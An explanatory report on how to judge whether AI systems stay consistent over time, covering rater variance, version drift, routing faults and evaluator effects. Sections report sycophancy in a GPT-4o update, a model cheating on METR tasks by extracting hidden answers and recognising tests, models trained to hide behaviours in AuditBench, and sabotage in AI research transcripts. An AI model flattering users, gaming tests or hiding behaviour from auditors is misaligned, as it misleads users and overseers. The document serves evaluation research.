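# Judging whether an AI system stays consistent over time: several raters, different observers

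## What does it mean to say that an AI system has stayed consistent?

An AI system is consistent to the degree that it behaves the same way when nothing relevant has changed. Most of the systems in question run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Companies use these systems for months to answer customers, write software and screen applicants, and the people who depend on a system want to know whether it still behaves as it did when they first tried it.

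An *observer* is anyone who judges an AI system, including a user who never formally scores anything. A *rater* assigns scores or labels to the system's outputs, and may be a person or another model. An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the system and chooses its prompts, settings and tests. All three compare *occasions*, the times or versions at which someone samples the system's behaviour.

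Researchers have not agreed on what "consistent" means. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other, and papers that never define the term. Much of the confusion goes away when researchers who claim consistency say what differed between the answers they compared.

### Five claims under one word

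Take a shop whose assistant answers questions about returns. The shop allows 30 days and never changes that rule.

| Claim of consistency | What differs between the answers | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Across repeated runs | Nothing in the request | The same question brings "30 days", then "14 days" |
| Across rewordings | The wording, with the meaning unchanged | One phrasing brings "30 days", another "14 days" |
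| Across users | The person who asks | Two customers under the same rule get different periods |
| Across sessions | The conversation, with or without memory of earlier ones | Monday's chat gives 30 days and a new chat on Thursday gives 14 |
| Across versions or months | The date, the version, or both | The answer was 30 days in March and is 14 in September |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a tester asks an assistant "How long do I have to return this?" ten times and gets "30 days" every time, then asks "When does my right to return this run out?" ten times and gets "14 days" every time. The assistant's answers are perfectly repeatable but inconsistent across rewordings, and a tester who used only one phrasing would have missed the inconsistency.

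**Repeated runs.** Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes a model more likely to choose words it would normally avoid. A temperature of zero does not remove all variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, meaning that the models used tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and outcomes still differed between runs. Likely causes include small rounding differences and the load on the provider's computers.

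Their measure of consistency on a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four out of five score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. Five failures out of five also score 1, so an agent that never succeeds counts as perfectly consistent. The average score across tasks was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

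An agent's accuracy does not show whether it is consistent. Two agents can succeed equally often even if one fails the same tasks every time and the other fails different tasks in each run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out to NIST, the American standards body, that only the first agent's failures allow a targeted repair.

**Rewordings.** Real measurements show something similar to the invented shop example. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models in several phrasings, with random word choice switched off. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of phrasings and agreed in 92 to 98% of cases that both asked exactly the same thing. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points between the original wording and the rewordings,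 but the answers to up to 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The models were from the GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 generations, which are now old, but Rabanser and colleagues included newer ones and found only modest gains in robustness to rewording.

How much wording matters depends on what the tester scores. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from images how far a task has progressed. Their scores varied by an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the same request was repeated and 0.52 when the instruction was reworded. Rewording made much less difference on open-ended prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the answers of 42 models by similarity of meaning and found an average of 0.821 between answers to an identical prompt and 0.781 between answers to rewordings of it. Both findings can hold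 because two long answers may be close in overall meaning but differ in the one figure that makes an answer right or wrong.

**Users.** Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Tesla appeared in 35% of the answers they received about which companies to recommend, compared with 93% when the researchers queried the models through a connection with no memory of a user. Some such differences are acceptable. According to *Who's Asking?* (2025), a system may adapt its phrasing to the person but should keep the factual content the same. Anyone claiming that a system is consistent across users therefore has to state which parts of an answer should not vary.

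A new conversation may start from nothing or carry over memory from earlier ones, and consistency needs to be tested separately in each case. *PICon* (2026) tested persona agents, which are models that play a particular person, by wiping the context and asking the same basic questions again. Average consistency ranged from 0.31 for one group of agents to 0.92 for another. Random word choice does not explain the low scores, because the weakest group dropped to 0.15 when that randomness was switched off and the questions were shuffled. *Momento* (2026) found a different problem when memory carries over. In simulations of users who return over days and weeks, agents relied too heavily on the history and failed to check the user's current situation.

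In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch fixed while varying the founder's name and university. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated release of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, with 5,400 calls each time. The bonus for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, from a standardised effect of 0.47 to 0.37, and the bonus for French names fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect survived the stricter correction for testing nine at once. The evidence therefore favours a real shift but doesn't establish which effects changed. The 2025 run also did not log which model the provider reported serving.

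### The model and the deployed system

Strictly speaking, the model is a set of weights, the numbers that training produced. Users rarely deal with the weights alone. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes the model as the core engine and the AI system as the complete product around it, with document search, safety filters, tools and sometimes other agents. The deployed system also includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), any memory of past conversations, the routing that sends a request to one model or another, and the software that serves the answers.

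All of this can change while the weights stay as they were. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI developer Anthropic, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium.
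- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies.

Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April. By its account, developers who used the models through its API were never affected. Users who complained that the product had changed were right, even though the model had not changed. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so two users of the same product could have noticed different faults in different weeks.

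The opposite also happens, when the name stays the same but the model changes. Facchini notes that from 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini calls this *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but changes its delivery, for instance through new safety filters or default settings. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) also describes providers that update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while customers keep sending requests to the same address. Facchini could not tell from the outputs which kind of drift had affected GPT-4.1. An outside tester can usually establish only that the outputs returned under a given name have changed. To make a claim about the weights, the tester needs access to them or a trustworthy record from the provider.

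### What goes into a score

Every score depends on four things: the system, the observer, the sample of tasks and chance. Suppose the average rating of the shop's assistant falls from 4.2 in March to 3.8 in September. The assistant may have got worse, the raters may have become stricter, or the September questions may have been harder. The drop may also be due to chance, with the same raters and the same questions producing an average of 4.2 one week and 3.8 the next even though nothing has changed. Statisticians call the part of the spread in scores that comes from each source a *variance component*.

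Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, opens with a team that ranks ten language models and finds the top two swapped when a colleague repeats the evaluation the next day. The models are the same, but the prompt template, random seed and group of annotators differ slightly. In the chapter's simulation of such reruns, disagreement between raters is the largest source of variation that an evaluator could do something about. The simulation uses disturbance sizes chosen for the chapter, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how large it usually is.

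Good design can hold some of the four sources constant. Facchini used the same prompts on both dates and had a program read the amounts from the replies, so no rater's opinion was involved. Any change therefore came from the system or from chance. To gauge chance, Facchini repeated the test after five weeks. The elite-university effect changed only from 0.37 to 0.38, compared with a change of 0.10 over the year. For female founders, and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the change over the year was not much larger than the change over five weeks and may be ordinary variation.

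The sample of tasks still matters in that study because the tasks use only 36 founder names. The fall in the elite-university effect is statistically significant when every call counts as a separate observation (p = 0.029 after correction), but not when the analysis allows for how other names might have changed the results (p = 0.585). The effect may have fallen for these names, but the study doesn't establish that it fell for founders in general.

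### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* if it would give the same result when repeated on the same thing. It is *valid* if it measures what its user claims it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but still wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary randomly cannot be valid, because they carry little information about the temperature.

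Engineers also use "reliability" for a property of the system itself. Princeton University quotes the definition that NIST adopted, the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval" under given conditions. These two uses are easy to confuse in discussions of AI. An assistant that fails three times in ten is unreliable in the engineer's sense, but a test that gives that failure rate every week is a reliable measurement.

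Repeating a measurement is a way to check it only if the thing measured stays the same. A laboratory can test its thermometers in a water bath kept at a constant temperature, but the user of a hosted AI system cannot keep the system constant. If the system's scores in March and September differ, the measurement may be poor or the system may have changed, and the user cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

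Problems with validity are harder to see. The models that Faghih and colleagues tested kept roughly the same average accuracy while many individual answers flipped, so average accuracy is a poor measure of consistency, even if it measures accuracy well. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. That is strong evidence that the outputs changed, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, because stray formatting around sound code can also stop it from running. Repeating a test also does not expose a steady bias. If a model used as a rater tends to prefer whichever of two answers comes first, it will do so again on every repeat, and the repeats will agree even though the ratings are biased.

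### Two ways in which the observer matters

Two people may disagree about whether a system has changed because it behaved differently with each of them. One customer of a shop might have a long purchase history that the system uses in every reply, while another starts each conversation afresh. They could apply the same standard and still reach opposite conclusions, each correct about the replies they got.

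Or they may *judge the same behaviour differently*. Both read the reply "Returns close after 30 days"; one gives it 4 out of 5 for being clear and the other gives it 2 for being curt. A rater's lasting tendency to mark lower than other raters on the same material is called *severity*. Severity doesn't distort a comparison over time as long as the same raters score both occasions, since it lowers both sets of scores alike. But if a lenient rater scores the March replies and a severe one scores the September replies, an unchanged assistant will appear to have declined. A rater's standard can also shift between the two dates, so even a single rater's scores may show a change when the system hasn't changed.

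Having both people judge the same saved replies helps separate the two explanations. If they now agree, they probably disagreed before because they had received different replies. If they still disagree, their standards differ, though the system may also have treated them differently.

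## Do different observers see the same system?

A request to a hosted system goes through several stages, and two users who report opposite trends may have parted ways at any of them:

1. The provider's software picks a server and a version to handle the request. During a staged release, only some users get the new version.
2. The product adds material that the user may never see, such as the system prompt and notes from earlier conversations.
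3. The user's wording and choice of task bring out some of the model's abilities and leave others unused.
4. The model may adjust its answer to opinions the user has expressed, or behave differently if the request looks like a test.

Suppose the shop tests a slightly worse version of its returns assistant on half its customers in March and on the other half in April. In April the first group gets the old version back and notices an improvement, while the second group notices a decline. The average rating across all customers could be the same in both months.

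### Prompting habits and the 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In mid-2023 many users believed that ChatGPT had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of the two models behind it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most striking result came from 500 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?" GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

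Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "no" would score 0%, though neither can tell whether a number is prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that both versions of both models were mostly guessing. GPT-4 had switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite", and GPT-3.5 had switched the other way.

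Narayanan and Kapoor may have overstated their case. When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always guessed "prime" would score about 50% on an even mix, so the March version seems to have done somewhat better than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise, and this may explain part of the difference between the two results.

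They argued more broadly that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. Companies regularly adjust their models after the main training, and these adjustments can bring out an ability or suppress it. A user who tries only one kind of prompt can't tell whether the model has lost the ability or now needs a different request.

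A second arithmetic task shows how much the kind of prompt can matter. A happy number is one that reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of its squared digits. For example, 19 gives 82, 68, 100 and then 1. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count happy numbers, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
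| GPT-4, asked to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | −48.4 |
| GPT-4, without that instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to reason step by step | 30.6% | 48.2% | +17.6 |
| GPT-3.5, without that instruction | 32.2% | 27.6% | −4.6 |

If two people had given GPT-4 this task and only one had routinely asked for step-by-step reasoning, they would have reported opposite trends. They would also have disagreed about GPT-3.5, with each person's trend reversed. Chance may explain the changes of about five points, but it is unlikely to explain the 48-point fall.

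What observers see also depends on how they use the answers. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. But once Chen and colleagues removed the formatting marks that the June version put around its code, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 52% to 70%. A company whose software ran the replies automatically would have seen a sharp decline, while a programmer who copied out the code by hand would have seen an improvement. The researchers also tested a ready-made tool that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% over the same three months, partly because the tool had been unable to read the format of some March replies.

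By the end, the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported no evidence that capability had been lost, though slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it. This does not prove that no capability was lost. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can do as much harm as a loss of capability to someone whose prompts or software stop working. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

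The trend an observer sees can also depend on which dates they compare. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over several months on the task of identifying the emotions in a text. Its F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly reported emotions, was 24.90% in June, 28.88% in July and 25.10% in September. An observer would have seen improvement by comparing June with July, but decline by comparing July with September. The problem also affects newer models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

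### Faults that reached only some users

A provider's servers can handle even identical requests differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. In the first, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs, and the replies were worse. From 5 August this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

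The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 users send 100 requests each and 0.8% of all requests go wrong, which makes 800 bad replies.

- If the fault strikes at random, about 550 users get at least one bad reply, but very few get more than three.
- If the fault sticks to a user for all 100 requests, 8 users get nothing but bad replies and the other 992 see no fault at all.

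The overall error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, eight people will insist that the system is broken and everyone else will honestly say that it works.

Customers' experience also depended on where they bought access. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third disrupted how the model picked its next word. Neither affected customers on either platform. Under the third fault, the same prompt might work once and fail the next time, so even one person could get conflicting impressions. Anthropic says the mixture of symptoms looked like random degradation and pointed to no single cause.

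The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 also affected users differently depending on how they worked. Someone who finished each session in one sitting would never have encountered the bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, while someone who took a long break in the middle of a task could have returned to an assistant that repeated itself and forgot why it had made its edits. The lower default for reasoning effort affected most users, because they left the setting alone, but not those who chose a higher level.

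Many of Anthropic's own staff were using different builds from the public, reports InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. According to Anthropic, an internal experiment also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public build. An employee who told a customer that the product worked well could therefore have been accurately reporting what they saw.

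Both accounts come from the company at fault, and outsiders cannot check the shares of traffic. But the accounts explain how many sincere reports could conflict even if no one had changed their standards.

### An update that agreed with its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please people by flattering them, endorsing their doubts or fuelling their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, and on Monday began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a user could have used the old version, the new one, and the new one with the changed system prompt, before the old one returned.

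A sycophantic system also looks different to people with different opinions. If one user praises a business plan and another doubts it, the system may agree with each of them, and they could then give opposite accounts of its advice. If an observer complains to the system that it has got worse, it may agree with that too, so its agreement is weak evidence of whether it has changed.

Memory may widen the differences in what users see. OpenAI saw some cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Wang and colleagues found that answers in people's own accounts could differ greatly from answers given without any memory. A tester who starts every conversation without memory may therefore miss what long-term users see.

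Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The users and the testers had observed the same model in different ways. OpenAI judged the user trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and an agreeable reply can easily earn a thumbs-up. The expert testers spent a long time with each new model and knew the company's written principles for how it should behave, so they may have applied different standards as well as having different experience of the model.

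OpenAI released the update anyway and later described that as a mistake. Still, the testers' unease is weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. Nobody had flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt the same way about updates that turned out well.

### One model, several official scores

Professional evaluators can get very different results for one model, even when they write down their methods and keep their prompts fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for OpenAI's model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had used two *harnesses*, the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its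 moves and determines how much of the past it can see.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
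| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort makes a great difference to Astra, while one who used only the adapter would conclude that it hardly matters.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to test what a model can do with its own provider's features. OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too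 long. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it says ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex use these two settings. If so, the higher figures are closer to what its customers experience.

Scores from the Standard harness and from the adapter are both useful as long as nobody mixes them in a single trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness against Astra's 99.9% with the adapter. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain but about 37 points smaller than the published comparison implied.

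Evaluators can even disagree about a single set of test runs. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure Sol's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon under three scoring rules:

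- Cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule: about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- METR discards the attempts that involved cheating: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Cheating counts as success: more than 270 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the usual scoring rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol's estimate is more than twenty times higher, so the scoring rule affects whether Sol looks like a step forward. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using the same scoring rule might get a different result.

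A model may also detect that it is being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of testing in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. If a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use, evaluators and customers will each accurately describe only the behaviour they see. METR doesn't estimate how much this affected Sol's results, but warns that if later models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection. A fall in recorded misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model behaves better or that it has become better at detecting tests, and evaluators can't tell which from the count alone.

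### Complaints about an unchanged system

Users can also report a decline when the system has not changed. During the 2023 dispute, the software developer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off and people were noticing more of its flaws. He also complained that without release notes from OpenAI, customers could not know what had changed.

Harder tasks can produce the same impression. Suppose an assistant always solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. A new user gives it eight easy tasks for every two hard ones and sees it succeed 82% of the time. As the user grows more confident, they start giving it three easy tasks for every seven hard ones, and the success rate falls to 62%. The user correctly notices more failures, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

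A customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, describes a "honeymoon phase" after each new release, followed by a slow decline. Customers would see this pattern if a provider quietly cut quality after a launch, but also if their own enthusiasm faded or they moved on to harder work, so the complaint isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Customers have only Anthropic's word that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load.

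An investigation that finds no major fault doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about the assistant in October 2025, and Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported no conclusive large issue that would explain a steady decline. The team blamed a combination of shifts in behaviour over time and smaller faults. In January 2026 johnzfitch, a user, described another fault in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* and said it had been in the released program since 1 October. The developers merged a fix the day after the report, so the fault was probably real, but this doesn't establish that it caused the earlier complaints.

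### Records that would decide between the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, which observers can look for if they have kept the right records.

| Possible explanation | What to record | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users reached different versions or servers | Time, model name returned, product build, platform and settings | Bad replies cluster by version, build or platform |
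| Memory or hidden instructions differed | Everything sent to the model, including memory and the system prompt | The difference disappears when both users start with the same context |
| Prompting habits differed | The exact prompts | The difference follows the prompts when the users swap them |
| Tasks became harder | Early tasks and their results | The system still solves the early tasks as often as before |
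| Expectations changed | Old and new replies, with dates | People who don't know the dates rate both sets alike |
| The model recognised a test | The same task presented as a test and as ordinary work | Behaviour differs between the two |

Observers who record the times of their observations can compare them with a provider's notices. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), for instance, announced an investigation on 27 October into a possible problem with three services for software developers.

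Ordinary technical logs often don't show whether a system's responses have gotten worse. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that can switch to another provider when one fails. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* notes that a gateway records a success whenever a valid response arrives, even if the content is worse. The provider may not see everything either. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to find.

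Users who keep their own records can sometimes fill this gap. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, steps where the model reads a file, edits it or runs a program. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms match closely. A count of tool calls doesn't depend on the user's enthusiasm, but it could change with the kind of work, so a log needs to record the task as well as the reply.

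Two users who disagree can also swap prompts and each run both sets several times in their own account. If the same prompts get bad replies in both accounts, the users' habits explain the disagreement. If one account gives bad replies to both sets, the likelier cause is routing, version, settings or memory. Repeats are needed because some answers change by chance. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, far more than chance would produce.

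## What does a single evaluator or operator miss?

Comparing logs and swapping prompts takes at least two people, and many AI systems have only one person watching them. Suppose the shop's manager is the only person testing the returns assistant, and every month asks it the same twenty questions and scores each reply from 1 to 5. The record looks orderly, but the manager will miss several things.

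The questions cover only what the manager thought of. If the assistant gives wrong dates for gifts and no question mentions gifts, the fault can stay hidden for years. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, studied this problem with 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An *investigator agent*, itself a language model, chatted with each target and submitted up to ten guesses. Some targets gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and Sheshadri and colleagues write that an agent "cannot identify something it never observes". They then added a tool that made the target write the user's side of conversations. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target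 and 14 of 16 on another. The behaviour an automated auditor elicits can also depend on the background material its operator supplies, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026).

The manager also knows which version is being tested. Someone who knows that September's replies come from an upgrade may look for improvement, and the scores won't show how much this affected them. Hiding the version helps. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models alongside its own in 2025, a Claude model scored the conversations without seeing which model had produced them. This didn't hide the models completely, because they occasionally named themselves in their replies.

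A manager who chose the supplier will be embarrassed by bad results. Even an honest manager decides which questions to ask, when to stop testing and whether an odd reply counts as a fault. A company that tests its own product makes the same decisions and also chooses what to publish.

One set of scores cannot show how harshly the manager scores either. Suppose the shop has agreed to replace the assistant if its average score falls below 3.5, and the manager's scores average 3.4. A colleague who read the same replies might have given them an average of 3.9, in which case the shop would keep the assistant.

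Finally, the manager's standard may change over time. A manager who becomes stricter by 0.05 points a month will lower an unchanged assistant's average by 0.3 points in six months. A reviewer who scores every batch has the same problem. Rescoring old replies can reveal the change, but only if someone saved them and the reviewer doesn't remember the earlier scores.

### Different findings from the same recording

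Researchers have measured how much evaluators of ordinary software differ. In a usability test, evaluators watch people use a program and list the problems those people run into. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems. Only 20% of these were on all four lists, and 46% were on just one. The average evaluator therefore found roughly half of what the group found. Agreement was better on severe problems, with 41% on all four lists and 22% on only one.

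Everyone watched the same tapes, so the program cannot have behaved differently for different evaluators. But the percentages depend on a judgement about when two differently worded reports count as the same problem.

Hertzum and Jacobsen later reviewed eleven studies covering three common methods in *The evaluator effect*. They found the effect among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. Agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues add in *Is What You See What You Get?* that evaluators are more likely to find different problems when they use different tasks, users or methods. People who watch an AI system in their own daily work have almost none of these in common, so their lists of faults should overlap even less than those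 of evaluators watching the same recording.

Evaluators of AI also differ when they examine the same record. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors looked for sabotage in complete records of AI research, twelve of which contained it. An auditor earned full credit for identifying how the sabotage worked and half credit for a partial diagnosis. The researchers then combined the reports on each record, keeping the best diagnosis of each act of sabotage.

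| Audits combined | Major sabotage | Minor sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25.2% | 18.4% |
| Two | 37.9% | 29.6% |
| Three | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| All available | 50.0% | 43.8% |

A second audit raised the score for major sabotage by half, but all the auditors together still earned only half the possible credit. The combined scores are also a best case, achievable only if someone can pick out the correct diagnosis when the reports conflict.

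Checking what several evaluators find can take a lot of work. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models searched a standard AI test for 24 known faults. The best model found 13, while the five together found 20. But the five also produced 272 findings that didn't match the known faults. The researchers judged 24 of these to be strong signs of a real inconsistency, and those 24 covered five separate cases.

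A single evaluator finds different things on different attempts. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI models audited software three times under each set of instructions. At best, between a quarter and a half of the previously unpublished defects found in any of the three audits appeared in all three. When one of the models worked without guidance, no such defect appeared in all three of its audits. A fault that is reported in September but not in March may therefore already have been present in March.

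### How the chance of detection adds up

If n evaluators work independently and each finds a fault with probability p, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026) applies this formula to small AI explorers that search a virtual world for anomalies. Six of them together triggered more anomalies than a single, much more capable model.

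If p = 0.3, the chance that all five evaluators miss the fault is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so at least one finds it about 83% of the time. This holds only if every fault is equally easy to find and the evaluators are independent. In each row below, one evaluator finds 30% of the faults on average.

| Faults and evaluators | Share that five evaluators find |
|---|---|
| Every fault has probability 0.3 | 83% |
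| Half the faults have probability 0.55 and half 0.05 | 60% |
| Half have probability 0.6 and nobody ever finds the rest | 49% |
| All five evaluators always find the same faults | 30% |

In the second row, five evaluators find 98% of the easy faults but only 23% of the hard ones. In the third row, they share a blind spot, so no number of evaluators can find more than half of the faults. Five people who all test the returns assistant in English might share such a blind spot if it fails only in Polish. Judge models (language models used as raters) can also share errors.

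Faults differ greatly in how easy they are to find. The investigator agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 35.5% of runs overall, but it identified an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent summaries from Petri, a tool that tests a model with prepared scenarios, overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%. The agent found the deference more often, in 41 of 64 runs, but the concern for animals less often, in 37.

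A second investigation is more useful if it works differently from the first. Suppose an operator can run only two investigations and their results are independent. Two ordinary ones would have about a 46% chance of finding the deference. Replacing one of them with an investigation that uses Petri would raise that chance to 74%, while lowering the chance of finding the concern for animals only from nearly 100% to 97%.

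Sometimes changing the method helps far more than repeating it. On one target, the ordinary agent detected a bias against AI regulation in just 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five independent runs would detect it is about 28%. With a tool that supplied varied openings for the target's replies, the agent detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

### Auditing games

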